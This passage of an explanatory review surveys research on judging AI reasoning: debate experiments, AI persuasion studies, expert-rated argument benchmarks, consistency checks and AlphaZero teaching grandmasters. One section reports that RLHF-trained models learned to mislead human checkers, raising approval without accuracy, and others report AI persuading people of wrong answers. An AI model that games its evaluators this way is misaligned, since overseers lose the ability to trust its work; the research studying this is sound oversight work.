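If the judges had reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right with probability *p*, their expected accuracy would have been 37% + 47% × *p*. That is higher than the 70% that judges reached after debates if the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the judges would get about 79%, but they would get 90% by accepting everything the adviser said. The formula probably slightly overestimates the judges' accuracy, because questions that fool a good adviser tend to be hard for the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly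 on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. The AI judges were worse at spotting this adviser's errors than the errors of an adviser who had been told to argue for a wrong answer.

People who just want an answer may therefore be better off with one reliable adviser than with a debate. But hearing from one adviser doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether that adviser is reliable. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges caught an AI system's wrong choices much more often when a second system argued the other side, though they also accepted its right choices slightly less often.

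### More approval, no more accuracy

Developers often train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Forethought warns that this could simply make the model more persuasive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how large this effect can be. They had people check a model's answers before and after such training, on comprehension questions and programming problems with known solutions. They tried two kinds of feedback for the comprehension questions: ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and general chatbot ratings. For programming, the feedback came from a simple automatic test designed to imitate how people check code. Training barely improved the accuracy of the model's answers.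 The table shows how people's judgments of those answers changed.

| Task | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, specific feedback | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Comprehension, general feedback | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

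In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They were experienced readers and could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. More time might have helped, and the models were small even for 2024, so these exact figures probably don't apply to current systems. But they show that people's approval of a model can rise when the model hasn't improved.

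### Persuading people of true and false things

A persuasive AI system can lead people towards the truth or away from it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader argued for an answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether its answer was right or wrong. It raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

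*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI system or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved opinions 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence,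 and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. People rated the restricted systems' arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount.

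Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't measure whether people moved closer to the truth, because a policy proposal isn't true or false. They used software that searched the web to check the factual claims in the conversations. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, because the slowed AI systems made about 12 per conversation and the debaters who tied with them made only about five.

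The AI systems' effect on opinion also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. Nobody asked participants to look for errors or paid them to find any, so the experiment doesn't show that people can't judge an argument when they try. But it is a good reason not to treat "the experts found it convincing" as evidence that an AI system has understood something they hadn't.

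### When a weaker judge reaches the truth

Judges have done best when they could rely on verified evidence. They reached 88% accuracy with checked quotations from a story, 70% with cited sources on Covid-19, and 58% on little-known technologies with no source to quote. But these studies differed in their judges as well as their subjects. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, while each of Carro and colleagues' judges saw a single debate. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need verifiable evidence, because without it a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. For other subjects, they suggest sources such as published literature, experimental data and simulators.

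The length of the argument has had little effect so far, but all the debates were short. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped an AI judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, but not a standard one. No human judge in these experiments evaluated an argument as long as a scientific paper, where there is more room to hide a mistake.

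The effect of the gap in ability between judges and debaters is less clear. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges gained most when they were somewhat weaker than the debaters, since the weakest judge couldn't follow the arguments and an equal one had nothing to learn from them. Carro and colleagues' human judges may have been further behind the debaters than any of the AI judges, yet they benefited. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use experiments with AI judges to support a simpler hypothesis, that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. This fits most of the results, but applying it requires knowing how good the critic is, which again takes questions with known answers.

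High confidence is a useful sign that a judge is right, at least after a debate. Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those judgments were right. At the same threshold, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time. Judges with similar confidence therefore had very different accuracy in the two studies, and the researchers could discover this only because they knew the answers.

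Judging is probably harder on questions that experts still argue about than on the ones in these experiments. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and called the question unambiguous. In every experiment, one of the two answers was right, so one debater always argued for the right answer. On an open question, both answers may be wrong. If there is a 40% chance of that, a judge who picks the right answer 88% of the time when it is available will be right only 53% of the time overall. Two copies of the same model may also share a mistaken assumption, such as confusing heat with temperature, and then their debate is unlikely to expose it.

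The judges also differed from the experts whom an AI system might surpass. They were mostly members of the public or people who hadn't read a particular story, and a few well-chosen facts could correct their mistakes. A marine biologist assessing an AI system's new theory of fish stocks may already know all the facts cited and lack only the idea that connects them. None of these experiments had specialists judge reasoning in their own field that was better than their own.

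## Whether AI systems recognise good reasoning

Specialists have little time to judge AI systems' arguments, and nobody knows how well they would judge reasoning that is better than their own. An AI judge could read a thousand arguments in an afternoon, and many researchers already use AI judges to grade ideas, debates or explanations. These grades are useful only if the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. An AI system that writes good arguments may still be unable to do this, just as a student can reproduce a proof perfectly and still accept a faulty version of it.

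### Producing and judging in the same system

People are usually better at recognising good reasoning than at producing it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well language models generate answers, tell whether an answer is flawed (discrimination) and say what the flaw is (critique). Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect flaws that they didn't describe. A model with this limitation can mark an answer down without being able to explain why to a doubtful reader.

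A year later, Peter West and colleagues reported that models could write as well as people or better, but did worse than people on questions testing whether they understood such writing. People can usually understand such writing before they can produce it.

Newer models seem better at recognising their own failures. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, might have in 1922. Basu himself credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum.

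The researchers showed each model its own answers that had earned less than half marks, each alongside the historical text. The reasoning models preferred the historical text 71% to 84% of the time. If a model guesses whenever it can't tell the difference, it could tell in 42% to 68% of cases. So these models could often recognise a better answer than the one they had produced.

The test may overstate the models' ability to recognise good reasoning. Claude models had done the original marking, so every weak answer in the test had a flaw that an AI judge could already detect. The models also had the real text beside their own. Underwood and colleagues had earlier found that people can pick out a genuine historical passage when they see it next to an AI imitation, but can't necessarily rate a passage on its own. The team suggests that imitations of the past may be unusually easy to criticise,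 or that reasoning models have changed the balance between producing text and criticising it.

*PotARCin* (2026) found a similar gap on the coloured-grid ARC puzzles. Models wrote down each puzzle's rule as a program, and the researchers checked whether their other answers followed it. On the standard puzzles, GPT-5.4's answers matched its own rule 94% of the time when it sorted ready-made grids into right and wrong, and 77% of the time when it had to produce a grid. However, sorting is easier to match by luck than producing a whole grid, because each answer is yes or no and most of the grids were wrong.

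On some tasks, models are no better at recognising good work than at producing it. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, argue that a high score for correct answers often hides an inability to distinguish valid reasoning from plausible errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies how models recall and check facts, cites an experiment in which one model was no better at checking factual answers than at giving them. The paper also warns that gaps between recognising and producing may have different causes on different kinds of task. A result about imitating Victorian prose is therefore weak evidence about how well models judge philosophy.

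A mediocre judge of arguments can still be a useful filter. Suppose one in ten of a model's arguments is good, and the model accepts 80% of its good arguments and 20% of its bad ones. From 100 arguments, it will accept 8 good ones and 18 bad ones. This filtering raises the share of good arguments from 10% to 31%, but most of the accepted arguments are still bad.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

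LMCA, or Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests judgment on conceptual questions that no historical text or hidden rule can settle, in subjects including ethics, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. A model reads a position and an argument against it, then rates the argument. It scores well if its ratings resemble the experts'. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA as a collection of 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it in collaboration with Anthropic.

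The experts rate arguments rather than conclusions because nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, is true. But people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an objection that the theory struggles when amounts of wellbeing are infinite. Without deciding whether the theory is true, a rater can see that this is a sensible reply to someone who hasn't considered such cases, but nearly irrelevant to someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite ones.

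The experts give each argument, or critique, seven ratings from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
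| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that Z has a 75% chance of being true because X and Y each independently have a 50% chance, and either would make Z true. A critique that completely disproves X lowers the chance of Z to 50%, which is a third less than before. The critique therefore has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1, and the product is 1/3. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for things like insight, clarity and mistakes to get the overall rating.

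The rubric scores a critique's strength separately from its correctness. An entirely correct critique can score near zero because it attacks a detail that the position doesn't need. A critique with one decisive argument and nine bad ones keeps the full strength of the decisive argument but loses marks for correctness. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds no strength, because the raters count only arguments about the question itself.

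To find out how subjective the ratings were, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. In the vast majority of cases where they had disagreed strongly, their ratings ended up within 0.3 of each other. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

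Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so lack of money doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Emery Cooper, the project's main rater, gave it 0.35. A rubric can't settle this disagreement, because how convincing the raters found the critique depended on how they felt about the example.

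### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that anyone can derive a conclusion about what *ought* to be from premises that say only what *is*. One position in LMCA claims to have done it, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

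One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

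The experts gave scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which is about the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The premise looks like a description of how reliable she is, but it is a moral claim, so the argument relies on an "ought" after all.

The two critiques are hard to tell apart by style. Both are short and clear, and both object to a hidden "ought" in a premise, so a judge has to check which premise contains it. Opus 4's written reasoning correctly identified the first premise as a description of a belief. It then claimed that the belief's content brought a moral claim into the premise, without checking whether someone could accept the premise and reject that claim.

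This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, and the model is usually more accurate. But Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, by reaching a wrong verdict without much reasoning. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes. Switching on their built-in reasoning modes made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that developers train those modes mainly on mathematics and code, and the benefits don't carry over to philosophy.

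At the time, other experts agreed with Cooper more closely than any model did. On the 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper rated, his ratings had an average error of 0.139 against hers, where 0 means perfect agreement. GPT-5, the best model then, had an average error of 0.208.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

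| Part | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments, ideally as the experts did | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | About 100 |

Decision theory is the study of how to choose rationally. DTBench concentrates on questions about unusual situations that AI systems might face, such as having to make a choice while an exact copy of you faces the same one. These questions have answers that can be worked out, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

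LMCA's ceiling is below 100 because human ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. From the agreement among experts, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, or a score of about 85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

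Claude Opus 5 had the top score on 10 August, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. If it did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, its weighted average on the other two parts was only about 68. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. The August results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

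The index depends heavily on one person's judgment. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 arguments have only one. Checks by other experts suggest that she is careful and that her ratings aren't eccentric. But her colleagues did most of the checking, and the team acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. As with any score based on agreement with experts, a model that judged arguments better than Cooper would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with her.

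A correlation also doesn't measure how generous a judge is. If a model gave 0.4, 0.65 and 0.9 to critiques that experts rated 0, 0.5 and 1, its correlation with the experts would be perfect, even though it gave worthless critiques 0.4. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank arguments, but it matters a lot if she wants to know whether any of them is good enough to change her mind.

### Scoring new arguments and training a judge

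Researchers can use the same data to test whether a model writes good arguments. Suppose LMCA contains three expert-rated critiques of a position. One model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the other three critiques with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add a measure of models' own arguments to the index. Experts wouldn't have to read every new critique, but any mistakes the second model made in rating would make the first model's score less accurate.

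*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked for such errors in a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, and tried to remove them through training. In one held-out set, the expert had rated 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated 29% of these model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones 0.9 or higher. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it rated none of them that high.

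The model may have favoured AI writing for its fluent, confident style. Alternatively, the result may come from how LMCA was built. The team deliberately included some AI critiques that AI judges had rated highly, and some of those high ratings were mistakes, so the bad AI critiques in the collection may be unusually likely to mislead AI judges.

The researchers scored the judge by whether it put critiques of the same position in the right order. If the experts had rated two critiques 0.95 and 0.05, the penalty for reversing them was 0.90, while the penalty for reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 was only 0.02. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In a follow-up on one split of the data, the average error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training critiques. With twelve passes it fell to 0.053, although this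 run used fewer critiques.

The judge might have learned shortcuts. It could do quite well by recognising who wrote each critique, because long critiques by LMCA's researchers are nearly always strong and AI critiques are disproportionately weak. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge probably had not just memorised stylistic features. When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, the results were mixed after three passes and clearly better after twelve. The judge could still be using cues that rewording doesn't remove, such as which topics tend to go with strong critiques.

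Training another model to get high ratings from the judge is a harder test. That model will learn to produce arguments the judge overrates, much as models trained on human approval learned to win approval without becoming more accurate. The researchers haven't tried this test yet and expect it to be a major challenge.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. If someone defines a game as an activity done for fun, a professional who is miserable playing poker is a good counterexample, because poker is still a game. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and they repeated this.

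Drucker and Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged the quality of 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Ideally, a second group of philosophically trained readers would have judged them too. Another copy of Opus 4.5 judged the same 60. On average the people accepted 32% and Opus accepted 60%. Pairing each person's verdict on each counterexample with Opus's gives 300 pairs. In the table, the figures for the two kinds of disagreement come from Drucker and Mahowald, and the other two numbers follow from the acceptance rates.

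| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

A human rater agreed with 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. This evidence suggests that the model is fairly useful for ruling out bad counterexamples and much less useful for confirming good ones.

One disputed case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted it as a game that the definition wrongly excluded, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Four of the five people said it wasn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly was. LMCA's rubric would give no credit for citing psychologists, but ordinary usage is relevant evidence about what a word means, so the majority could be wrong here.

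People also disagreed with one another. Pairs of people gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items, and Opus agreed with individual people on 57% to 72%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each person. Opus therefore seems to have had roughly the same idea of a good counterexample as the people did, but a much lower threshold for accepting one.

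We can't interpret how well a model agrees with people unless we know how well people agree with each other. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on choosing the better of two arguments about everyday debate topics. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 with paid online raters. But only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell whether 0.493 is poor or about what another person would score.

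Overly generous judging can also undermine the process of improving a definition. In a longer experiment, three different models took turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and the share that were actually valid was probably even lower, since Opus is a generous judge. By the end, the models were mostly revising definitions in response to invalid counterexamples.

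### Reviewing research

Testers can check an AI reviewer of scientific papers by planting an error in a sound paper and seeing whether the reviewer finds it, or by comparing its judgments with which results later hold up. Both methods are better than comparing AI reviews with human ones, since human committees disagree about many of the same papers.

The evidence suggests that AI systems often recognise flaws in research that they cannot fix. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions, the agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents submitted papers with those faults anyway. Cooper and colleagues cite an early 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report found that agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong on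 problems where they could easily check their progress.

Models can also learn to predict fairly well which of two research ideas will score higher in tests, as the version of GPT-4.1 trained by Wen, Si and colleagues did. But a reviewer must also notice when an experiment doesn't support the claim made from it, and a method can score well even when the paper draws the wrong conclusion from its results.

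Tests with planted errors also need papers without them. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 papers, ten of which contain a planted error. It finds nine of the ten, but also reports serious errors in 50 of the 90 sound papers. It has caught 90% of the planted errors, but about 85% of its warnings are false. Success on such a test also doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a mistake that the whole field is making, because testers can only plant errors they have thought of.

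### Consistency checks

Researchers can find some mistakes without experts or known answers. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because it can't win without surviving. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this idea to test systems whose answers people can't check. They ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then see whether its answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

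The simplest check compares the probability a model gives to a claim, A, with the probability a separate copy gives to A and a second claim, B, both being true. "A and B" can never be more probable than A, because A is true whenever both are. Suppose A is "insects feel pain" and B is "farming insects is wrong". If the model gives A a probability of 30% and the copy gives "A and B" 40%, at least one answer must be off by five points or more, whatever the right probabilities are. If both were off by less, the right probability of A would be below 35% and that of "A and B" above 35%, which is impossible.

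ACCoRD, which makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, uses checks like this on conceptual questions. Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these checks, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers have approved by hand. Human review matters because a badly worded pair of questions could make sensible answers look contradictory. No one has to know whether insects feel pain to score the checks, so they would still work on a model that understood the subject better than any philosopher.

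Failing a consistency check doesn't show that a system is worse than human experts. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. They took 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.09% of them, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In one case, even a novice could see that something was wrong. Given a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but put it at zero once that move had been played.

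Giving Leela eight times as much search cut these failures to between a third and a seventh of their original number. But a random sample can make a system look more reliable than it is. When the researchers used software to look for positions that would produce contradictions, they found up to nine times as many as random sampling had. They also found contradictions in bail decisions, where mistakes could do more harm than in chess. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

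*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures how serious a contradiction is by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. She would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

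More consistent forecasters also tended to get better Brier scores, so consistency is a useful sign of accuracy before the outcomes are known, at least among the forecasters tested. The link might weaken if developers trained models to pass the consistency checks, because a model can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

A model that is right about everything must be consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee that any of its answers are right. A program that treated every basic claim as a separate coin toss would give A 50% and "A and B" 25%, and would pass the check without knowing anything about insects or farming. Two models could also both pass if one gave A 10% and the other gave it 90%, as long as each model's other answers fit, although they can't both be close to the truth. The same limit applies to tests of how consistently a model uses concepts. *The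 Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model applies a concept in the same way when it writes an answer and when it evaluates one, so a model that always confused heat with temperature could get a perfect score.

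## What experts learn from AI systems

An AI system can pass every consistency check without knowing anything that experts don't. A transfer test checks whether experts do better on new cases after learning from the system, as they should if it knows something they don't and can explain it to them. For example, researchers could ask marine biologists to name the causes of twenty fishery collapses, let them study an AI system's account of why fisheries collapse, and then ask about twenty other collapses. The researchers could then compare the biologists' scores, say 8 right answers before and 13 after, without having to judge whether the account was deep or merely appealing.

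The biologists have to work alone in the second round, because advice can improve people's answers while it is on the screen even if it teaches them nothing. The second set of collapses also has to be new, because otherwise the biologists could do well by memorising the first set.

### Teaching as a sign of understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) uses teaching as a criterion for whether a machine understands. It starts from the view of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands Newton's account of the tides can see at once that tides would be higher if the moon were nearer. By this standard, AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes,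 however accurate, don't directly provide understanding.

Krenn and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for scientific understanding. A system has gained it if it can recognise such consequences and use them in a new context, or if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. In the test they propose, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, the teacher understands the theory.

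A 2022 paper found no system that had gained new scientific understanding by itself, either in the literature or in accounts collected from dozens of scientists. But it did find cases where computers produced surprising results that people turned into understanding. In one case, a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where the researchers had expected ordinary NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process in acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation. The researchers learned something from the program, though it presumably understood nothing. So when experts improve, this shows that the system's output contained something worth learning, but we need other evidence to show that the system understood it.

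This test relies on a referee's judgment, and Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the theory is true. A teacher could pass by fluently explaining phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, because teacher and student would explain it equally well. To compare a system with experts, it is safer to replace the referee with new cases that have a ground truth.

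Insights too complex to teach are a harder problem. Krenn and colleagues believe that transfer should always be possible, even if the insight is far beyond what experts know. But suppose a system's account of a fishery depends on 300 interactions between species. The system answers 90% of what-if questions correctly, and biologists answer 60%. No biologist can keep 300 interactions in mind, but learning the five most important raises their score to 70%. The transfer test then detects a third of the system's advantage. If no five interactions mattered much more than the rest, it would detect almost none.

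On an ability-based account, this system understands the fishery better than the biologists do, whether or not they can learn from it. It would also meet Krenn and colleagues' first condition, which doesn't involve a student. They call the second condition sufficient, so a system could fail it and still understand, but they also write that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it. That seems too strong, since a physicist who can't explain quantum mechanics to a five-year-old still understands it. A failed transfer test may be due to the system, the lesson or the student, so it is much weaker evidence about the system's understanding than a successful one.

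### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The most careful test of whether top experts can learn from an AI system comes from chess, where programs have been stronger than people for decades. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could still find many human concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

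They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected. The network represents every position as thousands of internal values, and they looked for a weighted sum of these values that was at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one:

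*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the internal values in the preferred and rejected lines, and *v* is the list of weights. For instance, if the preferred line kept White's pieces active and the rejected line left them stuck, a sum that tracked activity would meet the condition. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. The researchers chose the list that met the condition and whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They called this list a concept.

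Many of these concepts were already known to chess players or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. They collected positions in which the concept shaped AlphaZero's plan, trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them and tested it on the rest. They required that, before this training, the early version agree with AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. As a control, they trained other early versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The versions trained on the concept improved more, even on random test positions, so the concept positions may have taught general chess skill as well as the concept.

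The second filter removed concepts already present in human play. The researchers put positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of internal values from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of grandmasters' patterns, whatever that number was. The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive. A concept that some grandmasters know can still pass the second filter if grandmasters rarely play that way.

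The students in the final experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions according to the paper. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

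In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move is worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

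| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports fits 7 of 16.) Together, the four raised their score from 13 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

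Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The evidence may be weaker than their statistics suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be luck alone.

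A bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control for the grandmasters like the one they used for the AI students. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might just have learned to distrust the natural move, which would help on puzzles from any concept. The researchers raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious moves anyway. A direct check would give each grandmaster new puzzles from concepts that only another grandmaster had studied. The four studied different concepts, so these puzzles already existed. If the grandmasters improved as much on these puzzles as on those from their own concepts, it would show that they had learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

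AlphaZero's move counts as the right answer in the puzzles, which is reasonable when the aim is to learn from a player that has shown it is stronger by winning games. The scores don't show whether the grandmasters became stronger players, because in a real game nobody tells them when a position contains an unusual idea.

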